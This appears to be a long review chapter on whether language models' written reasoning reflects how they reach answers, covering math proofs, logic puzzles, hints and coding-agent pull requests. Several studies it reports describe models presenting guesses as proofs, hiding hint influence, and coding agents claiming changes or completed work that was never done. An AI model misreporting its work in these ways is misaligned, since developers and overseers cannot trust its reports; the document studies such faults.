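In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) varied the length of a solution while keeping its calculations the same. They extracted the steps of each correct GSM8K solution as a graph, with calculations as nodes and links showing which earlier results each calculation uses. Qwen3-32B then wrote out each graph at four lengths, from about 19 words to about 285. For a problem about a boy's toys, a short version might contain only 6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9 and the start of the final doubling. A long version would also include what each number stands for and why the next operation follows.

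Six models, including Qwen3-32B itself, answered the question after receiving one of these texts, cut off before the final result. Even the shortest text raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly. Going from the shortest to the longest added 33 points for Mistral-7B, which started at 48%, but only 2 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which started at 97%.

For comparison, the researchers padded the shortest text with fluent sentences that contained no reasoning. They describe the padded text as matching the longest text in length, but it averaged about 119 words, so it is fairer to compare it with the second-longest text, at about 139 words. The table gives the differences in accuracy in percentage points.

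| Model | Padded text minus shortest text | Second-longest text minus padded text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

A fuller account of the same calculations helped all six models, while empty padding had almost no effect on five of them. Some sentences that seem unnecessary, such as a reminder that 14 is the number of toys, therefore helped a weak model use the calculation. But on yes-or-no questions that call for general knowledge, the longest text lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini and Yi-1.5-9B by about 4 points compared with the shortest.

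The models in this experiment read supplied text, which may affect them differently from writing their own solutions, so Wang and Reid also compared solutions that models had written themselves. They sampled many solutions to each problem and paired a short one with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. Long solutions look harmful without this pairing because models write more when they are struggling, but the pairing nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solution was 0.5 points less accurate on a set of 500 competition problems. Distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 were an exception, with longer solutions about 2 points more accurate.

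The researchers then had a model label the purpose of the extra text in the longer solutions, without knowing which solutions were correct. Checking a result was more common in pairs where the longer solution won than in pairs where it lost, but restating and elaborating were not. The finding about restating seems to conflict with the benefit that Hao and colleagues found for echoes, but both solutions in a pair may open with an echo, in which case the comparison would miss its effect. The finding does count against restating the problem repeatedly, as in the examples from Yao and colleagues.

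In a smaller test on 300 problems, Wang and Reid shortened models' own solutions from about 300 words to about 27, keeping every calculation, and found no measurable loss of accuracy.

### Removing the steps with the least effect

Compression keeps the calculations and discards the prose, whereas Zhao and colleagues removed the steps with the lowest True Thinking Score, which measures how much altering a step changes the model's confidence in its answer. The low-scoring steps include calculations as well as restatements, definitions of variables and checks. In one solution, a model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then verified the result. Altering the numbers in the verification changed the model's confidence in the answer by less than one part in 100 billion.

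A model can also ignore a check when it needs one to catch an error. The researchers introduced errors into earlier steps and left a correct check in place. In the cases they studied, the model ignored the check and gave the wrong answer. When they adjusted the model's internal activations in the direction associated with high-scoring steps, it gave the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases, so the check contained information the model could have used.

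The earlier pruning test showed that deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserves accuracy. Zhao and colleagues then trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own solutions with those steps removed, to see whether it would learn to write less. They compared this with training on solutions the model had written after seeing concise examples.

| Training | MATH: accuracy / tokens | GSM8K: accuracy / tokens |
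|---|---|---|
| None | 88% / 732 | 76% / 349 |
| Concise solutions | 79% / 496 | 79% / 324 |
| Solutions with low-scoring steps removed | 88% / 488 | 87% / 279 |

The researchers report a 66% reduction in length in the abstract, but their figures show a reduction of one third on MATH, from 732 tokens to 488, and one fifth on GSM8K. The 66% is close to the share of tokens that remained on MATH, which may explain the error. The corrected result is still useful, because training on concise solutions removed about as many tokens on MATH but lowered accuracy by nine points. The 11-point gain on GSM8K is harder to explain by pruning alone, since removing steps that have no effect should not make a model more accurate.

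### Polished proofs with a missing step

A solution can also leave out the step that everything else depends on. Deletion tests cannot find this omission, because they only remove text that is already in the solution.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for it in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard competition for university students. One problem asks for which positive integers *n* there are positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* with

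$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the correct answer, which is *n* = 1 only. For *n* = 2, it tried a single set of values, *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 2, which gives 14 on the left and 16 on the right. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any *n* ≥ 2, but the text contains no such examination. A proof for *n* ≥ 3 could show that *a*, *b* and *c* must all be even. Halving them would then give a smaller solution, and repeating this forever is impossible with positive integers. The case *n* = 2 needs a similar argument with 3 in place of 2. In its example for *n* = 1, the model also gives *b* = 3 and *c* = 2 but calculates with the two values swapped.

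The researchers used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions with correct answers. A model picked out the steps the written argument depended on, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered eight yes-or-no questions about each. If all eight answers indicated an unacknowledged illogical step, the researchers reviewed the solution by hand. They tested three pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025, and in each pair the reasoning model had fewer of these illogical steps than the ordinary one. A newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the original on 98.3% of steps and found a similar difference.

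The researchers found shortcuts even in solutions to the 2024 Putnam, which took place after the models' training data ended. Models may take some shortcuts because they have memorized the answer and don't need to derive it, but that is unlikely to explain these. When the models retried problems on which they had taken a shortcut, they took one again 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% overall.

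Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the strongest models called their own steps illogical when asked about them in a separate chat. They take this as a sign that the models were aware of the errors. The finding shows that a model can recognize an error when asked about it, but not that it recognized the error while writing. In either case, the claim of a "careful examination" misleads the reader. The model may have tried small cases and guessed the pattern, and the text presents that guess as a proof.

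*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false assertion can make a whole proof unsound even when every later step is locally valid and nothing looks wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested two ways of checking 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged. A model that assessed each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. A system that had to justify every step, and trace every outside result it relied on, rejected all 10. Its remaining errors came from unfamiliarity with specialist conventions, since experts leave certain properties unstated and a strict checker can mistake these accepted omissions for gaps.

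Graders also have to decide which omissions to forgive. The grading instructions in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) single out omitted algebra and steps that a proof calls trivial when they aren't obvious. *Mask-Proof* (2026) takes real proofs, hides formulas that later inferences depend on, and tests whether a model can restore them. This measures whether the model can supply a missing step, not whether it does so in its own proofs. The models in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) did very well at guessing whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail.

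A complete and correct solution may still be a justification for an answer the model already had. For *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), researchers had seven open models either solve a mathematics problem or justify a correct answer they were given. They then removed the instruction and ran the models on the finished texts. Probes of the models' activations could distinguish the two kinds of text in all seven models. Simple features of the text did little better than guessing in five models and only somewhat better in the other two. Since the models had only the finished texts as input, the two kinds must differ in ways that the simple features mostly missed. The probes did worst on models distilled from reasoning models.

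## Restating a logic problem instead of solving it

Missing reasoning is easier to find in logic puzzles than in proofs, because a program can check whether each sentence follows from the clues. One puzzle is set on an island with two types of people: knights, whose statements are all true, and knaves, whose statements are all false. A says that B is a knave, and B says that A and C are of the same type. The task is to work out whether C is a knight or a knave.

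If A is a knight, then B is a knave and B's statement is false, so A and C are different types and C is a knave. If A is a knave, then B is a knight and B's statement is true, so C is a knave like A. C is a knave in both cases, although the clues are not enough to determine which of A and B is the knight.

The table compares two invented traces that both give this answer.

| Restating trace | Label | Worked trace | Label |
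|---|---|---|---|
| Let us consider each statement carefully. | Comment | We can split the puzzle by A's type. | Comment |
| A claims that B is a knave, which is true exactly if A is a knight. | Copied premise | If A is a knight, B is a knave and lies about A and C, so C is a knave. | Valid new consequence |
| B claims that A and C are of the same type, which is true exactly if B is a knight. | Copied premise | If A is a knave, B is a knight and tells the truth, so C is a knave. | Valid new consequence |
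| Putting these statements together, C must be a knave. | Valid new consequence | C is a knave either way. | Valid new consequence |

### Labelling sentences with a solver

A solver is a program that looks for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ mean that A, B and C are knights. The clues become

$$a \leftrightarrow \neg b, \qquad b \leftrightarrow (a \leftrightarrow c)$$

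Only two of the eight possible combinations satisfy both conditions, one where A is the only knight and one where B is. A sentence follows from the clues if it is true in both combinations. To test this, the solver adds the sentence's negation to the clues and searches for a solution. If there is none, the sentence follows.

The solver can repeat the test with one clue at a time. A sentence that follows from a single clue is a copied premise. If it needs both clues, it is a new consequence. A sentence that makes no claim about the islanders is a comment. Any other sentence is an invalid step because it is false in at least one of the two combinations.

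A third trace contains such a step: "A says that B is a knave, so B is a knave. A therefore told the truth and is a knight. B lied, so A and C differ, and C is a knave." The first sentence treats A's claim as a fact, but the combination in which B is the knight is a counterexample. All three traces give the correct answer, so a grader who checks only the answer would give them the same mark.

The labels also fail to distinguish the last sentence of the restating trace from the real deductions, because the solver splits the cases itself and finds that the answer follows. A warning sign is that the answer is the trace's only new consequence. A stricter checker that requires every step to match a single rule of inference would reject the jump from the two clues to the answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* uses a simple proof language of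 this kind to test 24 models. Even strong models often wrote inferences that they rejected when shown them in isolation.

Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, have a model write each step in both English and a formal language, and a solver labels the formal version. They call a valid step novel if it meets three conditions:

- It does not follow from the general rules of the puzzle alone.
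- It is not equivalent to a clue.
- It does not follow from the earlier steps combined with those rules.

This definition has some odd results. "If A is a knight, B is a knave" counts as novel because it states only half of what A's statement implies, so it is not equivalent to the clue. The last sentence of the worked trace does not count as novel because the two cases before it already imply the answer. In a trace with no formal steps before the answer, "C is a knave" would count.

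Ali and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with a reward for novel steps and tested it on puzzles about who lives in which house and owns which pet. Their figures imply about 3.6 novel steps in an average trace of 19. The other steps may still contribute to the solution, since ruling out options using earlier steps does not count as novel. When the researchers left out the novelty reward, the average correct solution had 35 steps instead of 22, yet 98% of the steps that the solver could parse were still valid. A high share of valid steps therefore does not show that a trace is free of repetition.

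Some checkers test only whether a claim is consistent with earlier ones. Usmanova, Gao and colleagues built one for *SymStep* (2026) and acknowledge that it can accept an invented claim that happens to fit. On the island, "A is a knight" would pass because nothing rules it out, although it does not follow from the clues. Consistency checks are still useful for comparing a trace with its final answer. In one *SymStep* example, the reasoning correctly concludes that Adam is the engineer, but the final answer lists him as the teacher.

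All these checks depend on the translation from English. In Ali and colleagues' system, the model also translates the clues. If the model wrote "different" where B said "same", the solver would accept "C is a knight" as a valid consequence.

### Correct answers with unsound reasoning

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, measured how often correct answers come with valid reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers in the right format, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. They then tested it on knights-and-knaves puzzles and on ProverQA, a set of computer-generated logic problems. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was valid.

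| Test | Correct answer | Correct answer and valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves, three people | 99.8% | 68.6% |
| Knights and knaves, eight people | 94.3% | 47.9% |
| ProverQA, hard problems | 91.3% | 22.0% |

The model answered the three-person puzzles almost perfectly, but the judge rejected the reasoning for nearly a third of its answers. Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that rewarding only the answer can make reasoning less faithful, but their ProverQA results do not show a decline in validity. Before training, the model answered 46% of the hard problems correctly and gave valid reasoning for 9%, so about a fifth of its correct answers had valid reasoning. After training, it answered many more problems correctly, and about a quarter of its correct answers had valid reasoning.

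A solver can replace the judge if another model translates each step into logic. In *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the translation lists the facts that a step uses, any background assumptions and the conclusion, and the solver tests whether the conclusion follows. GPT-5-nano answered every question correctly on ProofWriter, a set of problems about applying stated rules, but 24.6% of its steps failed verification.

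That figure includes more than logical errors, because a step can also fail when the translation is faulty or the solver cannot decide. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of the questions correctly with 64.3% of its steps unverified, while Mistral-7B answered 68% correctly with only 18.9% unverified. Gemini's steps were probably harder to translate, since the more accurate model is unlikely to have made over three times as many logical mistakes per step.

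### Changing one word of the puzzle

If B says that A and C are *different* types, C must be a knight. When A is a knight, B is a knave and lies, so C is the same type as A, a knight. When A is a knave, B is a knight and tells the truth, so C is the other type, also a knight.

A model might restate the new version and still answer "knave". If it correctly writes "different" in the restatement, it copied the change but did not use it correctly to reach the answer. If it still writes "same", it may have misread the puzzle or recalled a familiar version. The restatement would then be wrong but could still reveal where the answer came from.

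If the answer changes to "knight" but the text still contains no derivation, the model may have worked out the consequence without writing it down. It may also have guessed, since there are only two possible answers, or used a shortcut such as answering "knight" whenever the puzzle contains the word "different". Changing A's statement as well helps distinguish these possibilities.

| A says that B is | B says that A and C are | C is |
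|---|---|---|
| a knave | of the same type | a knave |
| a knave | of different types | a knight |
| a knight | of the same type | a knight |
| a knight | of different types | a knave |

The shortcut gives the right answer in the first two versions and the wrong answer in the last two. A model that guesses at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. But the flawed method of believing whatever A says also gets all four right. It checks only the case in which A is a knight, and it works because C's type happens to be the same in the other case.

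A puzzle that Ali and colleagues use as an example would expose this flaw. It adds a statement to the original version: C says that A is a knight. If A were a knight, C would be a knave telling the truth, which is impossible. A must therefore be a knave, B a knight and C a knave. A model that treats what A says as true would still correctly identify C as a knave, so the question has to ask for everyone's type.

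### Altered versions of famous puzzles

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) makes similar changes to 25 well-known puzzles that models probably saw in training. Its 149 variants change details so that the usual answer no longer fits. The paper reports near-perfect accuracy on the originals. On the variants, o3 answered 59.7% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five smaller open models scored between 22% and 50%.

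In one familiar riddle, a condemned man should choose the room with lions that have not eaten for three years, because they must be dead. The researchers changed three years to three days. One model still chose the lions and explained that they would be dead or extremely weak. The explanation appears to justify a remembered answer with a claim that the new facts do not support.

Some failures are less clear. In a variant of the puzzle about three ants on a triangle, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they cannot collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude all gave the usual answer of 3/4. But the wording is strange, and one response stated that it took this to mean that each ant picks a direction at random. A careful person might also have assumed that the question contained a mistake.

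Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also classified individual steps in 50 reasoning chains from the five open models. About half the steps were sound, and 17–19% were "declarative statements", which repeat a clue or an earlier finding without drawing a conclusion. Between 25% and 35% reached a wrong conclusion. Fewer than 6% reached a correct conclusion from a flawed premise, which the researchers call "fortuitous correctness".

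The most common fault was a premise that gave too little evidence for the conclusion. Unsupported assumptions came next, followed by misrepresented clues and errors carried over from earlier steps. GPT-4o classified the faults and agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time, so small differences between these categories mean little. The share of declarative statements is also not a measure of empty solutions, because a model may repeat a clue just before using it.

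The researchers conclude that "thinking" improves results because o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. But these are different models, so the gap may have other causes. A fairer test would compare a single model with reasoning turned on and off.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor et al., 2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. The researchers gave 30 pairs of original and altered riddles to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation.

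The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while 100 human participants scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to most of the changes. All nine models ran with their reasoning modes off, so the results may not apply to the same models when they reason at length.

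Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether memorization was responsible. They gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This supports the view that models often recalled an answer and wrote an explanation to match. But the experiment did not test whether the explanation affected the answer.

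### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also add a hint without changing the puzzle. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 multiple-choice puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. They took 281 from an existing benchmark and wrote the other 164. Without a hint, the model got all but one right.

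The hints always pointed to option A, which was correct for 146 puzzles and wrong for 299. The weak hint was a user's opinion that the answer was A. The strong hint read "dev note: The correct answer is (A)". The researchers recorded whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint and whether it included a recheck of the reasoning, such as a search for another possible order.

| Hint | Mentioned, A correct | Mentioned, A wrong | Rechecked, A correct | Rechecked, A wrong |
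|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 62.3% | 62.9% |
| Weak | 4% | 29.8% | 54.8% | 71.9% |
| Strong | 1.4% | 94.6% | 45.2% | 99.7% |

The model almost never mentioned a strong hint that was correct, but it rechecked its answer less often when it had one, a statistically significant drop of 17 percentage points. The changes with the weak hint were not significant. The researchers also tried a subtler hint by making A the correct option in all eight worked examples. The model never mentioned this pattern, and its rechecking did not change significantly.

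When a strong hint misled the model, the text usually showed it. The model abandoned a correct answer for A in 31 cases and acknowledged the hint in 30 of them. For example, it once worked out that the raven was in the right position, which made B correct, and wrote that the developer's note contradicted this. It then answered A, and a reader can see that this did not follow from the deduction.

Cornish and Rogers conclude that the model's chain of thought is better understood as "post-hoc rationalisation". They argue that even if the model ignored a correct hint, a faithful account would report the choice to ignore it. This standard is too strict, because every explanation leaves something out. The drop in rechecking is better evidence. It shows that the hint influenced how the model continued after finding an answer, but not that the model wrote the deduction to justify an answer it already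 had. Cornish and Rogers also note that they measured only what the model wrote about rechecking, which may not match what it computed.

The puzzles were easy for DeepSeek-R1, so it had little need for the hint. On harder puzzles, the model might take its answer from a correct hint instead of deducing it, and its written steps might then be a justification for that answer. The experiment did not test this.

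### Reasoning that the labels cannot detect

Sentence labels describe the written argument, not the process that produced the answer, so a model that only restates the island puzzle may still have solved it internally. Solving the puzzle requires combining two statements, and the experiments with filler tokens showed that some large models can combine several facts without writing anything useful. The restatement may also have helped by giving the model a second copy of the clues.

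To check for internal deduction, a researcher can make the model immediately answer the four versions above and longer puzzles with more possible answers, then compare its accuracy with and without the restatement.

Every step in the worked trace is valid, but the model may have settled on "knave" before writing any of them. Forcing the model to answer before it writes any steps would test whether it already had the answer, though a single correct reply could be a guess.

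Another test is to change the worked trace so that the second case ends with "C is a knight". The two written cases then disagree, so no answer follows from them. If the model still gives its original answer, it may have ignored the change or corrected it, as in the earlier example of the girl's apples, so the researcher also has to read what it writes next.

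## Explanations of code patches that do not match the patch

A patch is a set of edits to a program, usually to fix a bug. Coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit code, often write text along with their patches, such as reasoning before an edit, a description of the change, or a report on the finished work. Developers can test the patch, but tests only check how the program behaves, so they can pass even when the text is false.

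Such text raises three separate questions: does it describe the change, does it identify the bug, and did that reasoning produce the patch? In an invented example, a function for averaging a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty, because it divides by a length of zero:

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The model writes, "I added a check for an empty list, so the function now returns 0," and changes the last line to this:

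```python
    return sum(xs) / max(len(xs), 1)
```

The function now divides the sum of the list by the list's length or by 1, whichever is larger. An empty list gives 0 ÷ 1 = 0, and the list 2, 4, 9 still gives 15 ÷ 3 = 5, so the tests pass. But the function does the same division every time, without the check for an empty list that the explanation describes. A developer who later wants an empty list to produce an error message would look for a branch that doesn't exist.

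The model could have explained the same patch in other ways.

| Explanation | Describes the change? | Identifies the bug? |
|---|---|---|
| "I added a check that returns 0 for an empty list." | No | Yes |
| "The divisor is now at least 1, because some lists contain zeros." | Yes | No |
| "The divisor is now at least 1, so an empty list no longer causes division by zero." | Yes | Yes |

None of these sentences shows whether the reasoning produced the patch. Even the accurate sentence could not have produced the patch if the model wrote it afterwards. If the model wrote the first sentence before the patch, it may have planned a check and then written a familiar shortcut instead.

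### Pull requests that claim missing changes

On GitHub, a contributor proposes edits in a pull request, which includes a title and description for the project's maintainers to review. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They scored how well each description matched the change:

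$$s = 0.3\,s_{\text{scope}} + 0.4\,s_{\text{files}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{task}}$$

The first term measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The second measures whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among the files changed. The third measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The researchers flagged a description as highly inconsistent if it scored below 0.61. A description that mentions only unchanged kinds of file but is otherwise perfect would score 0.6, just below the threshold. The explanation of the averaging patch would probably pass, because it is a short description of a small bug fix and the score does not depend on what the code does.

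Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to test the score. Its precision, the share of flagged descriptions that were misaligned, was 0.742. Its recall, the share of misaligned descriptions that it flagged, was 0.548. These figures imply that the sample contained 42 misaligned descriptions and that the score flagged 23 of them, with eight false alarms.

Across the full set, the score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The true rate is probably higher. In the labelled sample, 19 of the 569 descriptions that passed were misaligned, and if that share held across the full set, the total would be closer to 5%. This estimate is rough because the researchers did not sample all scores equally. They also counted partly misaligned descriptions as aligned when calculating these rates.

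| Agent | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 8.7% (234 of 2,675) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 4.5% (31 of 682) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 0.9% (2 of 220) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.8% (128 of 16,779) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 0.4% (11 of 2,891) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

The researchers then classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly misaligned. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were generic or unfinished. The 45.4% figure is probably higher because many of these descriptions came from the flagged group, and the score gives the most weight to files that a description mentions but the patch does not touch.

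Among Copilot's faulty descriptions, 74% described changes that were missing from the patch. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the change is not empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This advice suggests that some of the descriptions were plans that the agent posted before doing the work and never updated. They may have accurately described what the agent was going to attempt, even though they don't match the patch.

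Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Part of the gap arises because more than half of the flagged ones came from Copilot, which had a low acceptance rate anyway. If maintainers had accepted flagged pull requests at each agent's usual rate, they would have accepted about 69%, so the mix of agents explains about 11 of the 52 percentage points. Most of the remaining gap also comes from Copilot. Flagged pull requests were still less likely to be accepted in a regression that controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But maintainers may have rejected them because the promised work was missing rather than because the text misled them.

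### High similarity between descriptions and changes

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, reached a more favourable conclusion from the same source of data. They compared 24,014 pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. A language model for code, CodeBERT, converted each description and each change into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers then measured how closely the two embeddings, $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, point in the same direction:

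$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{c}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|\,\|\mathbf{c}\|}$$

The average similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. A second model, GraphCodeBERT, gave 0.825 and 0.782. The descriptions and changes shared few words, with average overlap scores of 0.12 for agents and 0.10 for people.

These results do not contradict those of Gong and colleagues. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests, which excludes most of the kind that Gong and colleagues flagged. High similarity also does not show that a description is true. "I added a check for an empty list" and `max(len(xs), 1)` both concern the length of a list, so their embeddings could be close even if the code contains no such check. The lowest CodeBERT similarity for any agent's pull request was 0.72, so the model may give high scores to almost any description and change. Ogenrwot and Businge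 could have tested this by pairing descriptions with changes from other pull requests. When Gong and colleagues used a different embedding model to find misaligned descriptions, more than 90% of its flags in the labelled sample were false alarms.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared agents with people, which Gong and colleagues did not do, and found small differences. Agents' messages about individual sets of edits matched the code slightly better than people's did (0.72 against 0.68), while their summaries of whole pull requests matched those messages slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). On average, agents' descriptions therefore seem to match their changes about as well as people's do, but a small share of false claims can leave an average almost unchanged.

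False claims in coding agents' reports tend to overstate success, as 69.3% of the unfaithful claims did in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). In one case, an agent had to ensure that certain database tables had indexes, which speed up searches. After two tests passed, the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But if a table's key already combined several columns, the code stopped before the step that ensured the indexes existed. The tests had not covered such a table with missing indexes.

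*AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their actions. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, but none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, although it had never run that version. A developer can detect this kind of mismatch relatively easily by comparing the final file with the versions the agent ran.

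### Reasoning that mentions a missing check

Reasoning that a model writes before its code may also fail to describe what the code does. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, tested four small open models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) on 166 sections of real software requirements. The models planned C++ functions for each section, then wrote three to six steps of reasoning and the code for each function. A general prompt began "Write C++ code," while a secure prompt asked for "secure, robust, and defensive" code and mentioned input validation and memory safety.

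The secure prompt raised the share of reasoning steps about security from 7.1% to 18.1%. Little of this increase came from copying the prompt, since the share was still 16.2% after the researchers removed phrases repeated from it. The increase was about as large for requirements unrelated to security as for security requirements. The reasoning also became less specific, as the share of steps that referred to particular pieces of code fell from 46.5% to 38.2%.

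Among functions with reasoning and some code, the share whose code contained a recognisable check also rose, from 22.9% to 39.2%. But under either prompt, more than a quarter of all functions were stubs with little or no working code, and the secure prompt did not clearly increase the number of files that compiled. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the instruction changed the reasoning broadly but the code only in part.

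The contrast is smaller when both measures count functions instead of reasoning steps. The share of functions whose reasoning mentioned a check rose by about 19 percentage points, from 49% to 68%, while the share whose code contained one rose by 16 points. The frequency of mismatches is stronger evidence. Of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, 66.5% had no recognised check in their code under the general prompt, and 50.1% had none under the secure prompt. Because the secure prompt also produced more mentions, these mismatches made up about a third of all functions under each prompt.

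In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B had to write a function that validates a website's HTML. Its reasoning described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named software libraries for the job. The code consisted of comments and the line `return true`, so the function would accept any page.

The overall percentages are uncertain because the researchers' program relies on word matching. It searches the reasoning for words such as "validate", "ensure" and "empty", and the code for patterns such as a null test, a size comparison or an exception. Any check in the code counts, even if the reasoning described a different one. The program therefore misses some mismatches, such as a function that was supposed to validate a password but only tested whether a list was empty.

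The test can also report mismatches that do not exist. "Create an empty list" counts as mentioning a check, and a C++ version of `max(len(xs), 1)` might count as having no check, although it prevents the crash. The researchers removed "ensure" from another word list because human annotators found it too general, but kept it in this one. The annotators did not check this test. A developer could use such a test to screen code, or to reward agreement between reasoning and code during training, but a model could satisfy it by adding an irrelevant check.

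Under the secure prompt, 49.9% of functions whose reasoning mentioned a check contained one, compared with 16.7% of the others. The reasoning may have guided the code, or some requirements may have led the model both to mention a check and to write one, without the mention affecting the code.

### Working patches and wrong diagnoses

A model may fix a bug without understanding it. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 832 real Java bugs from the Defects4J collection. The models had to write a patch for each bug and show that they understood it, for example by identifying the tests that exposed it. They named exactly the right tests for only 23.0% to 40.9% of the bugs. Models tended to write better patches when they did well on the understanding tasks, but some patches passed all the tests even though the model had misunderstood the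 failure. In other cases, the model understood the failure but wrote a patch that did not work.

Cai and colleagues also examined 812 repairs by hand and found what they call repair hallucinations in 72.7% of them. In 45.9% of those cases, the model had misidentified the cause of the bug. Their definition of a repair hallucination includes any patch that does not compile, fails the tests or departs from what the program's developers intended, so the 72.7% is not a rate of false explanations.

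Models also explain bugs when they review code, and the explanation sometimes contradicts the verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. Five models had to state whether each solution met the requirement and then explain why. GPT-4o compared each explanation with the verdict, without judging the code itself. The table shows the results for four of the models.

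| Model | Contradictions | Most common direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | Rejected the code but defended it (93%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | Accepted the code but described faults (88%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | Accepted the code but described faults (73%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | Accepted the code but described faults (72%) |

Each model gave about 2,800 explained verdicts, so these contradictions made up roughly 2% to 6% of them. The prompt required the verdict first, so the explanation could not have produced it. A model may output "no" and then work out in the explanation that the code is correct. In that case, the explanation is more accurate than the verdict, and an automated system that uses only the verdict would reject good code.

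When the models correctly rejected buggy code, they identified the symptom, such as a wrong output, in 91% to 100% of their explanations, but the type of bug in only 38% to 75%. Some of these failures result from how the bugs were labelled. One function was supposed to count the digits of a number by removing them one at a time until it reached 0, but its loop stopped at 12. The model pointed out the faulty condition and explained that the loop should continue to 0, which would have been enough for a developer to fix the bug. Jin and Chen count this as a wrong diagnosis because the model described the fault as missing logic, while they had labelled it as a wrong value.

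The models also rejected many correct solutions, most often by claiming a logic error without giving an input that would expose it. To check such claims, Jin and Chen had the models propose a fix, then ran the original and the fixed code on the same tests. Suppose a model rejects the averaging patch because it doesn't check for an empty list, then adds that check. Both versions return 0 for an empty list and the same averages for other lists, so the supposed bug does not exist.

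With this method, the models rejected an average of 16.3% of correct solutions on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks, down from 54.8%. The method also let slightly more buggy code through for most models. It uses the program's behaviour, rather than another judgement of the text, to test whether the bug that the model describes is real.

### Looking for contradictions with MetaReJ

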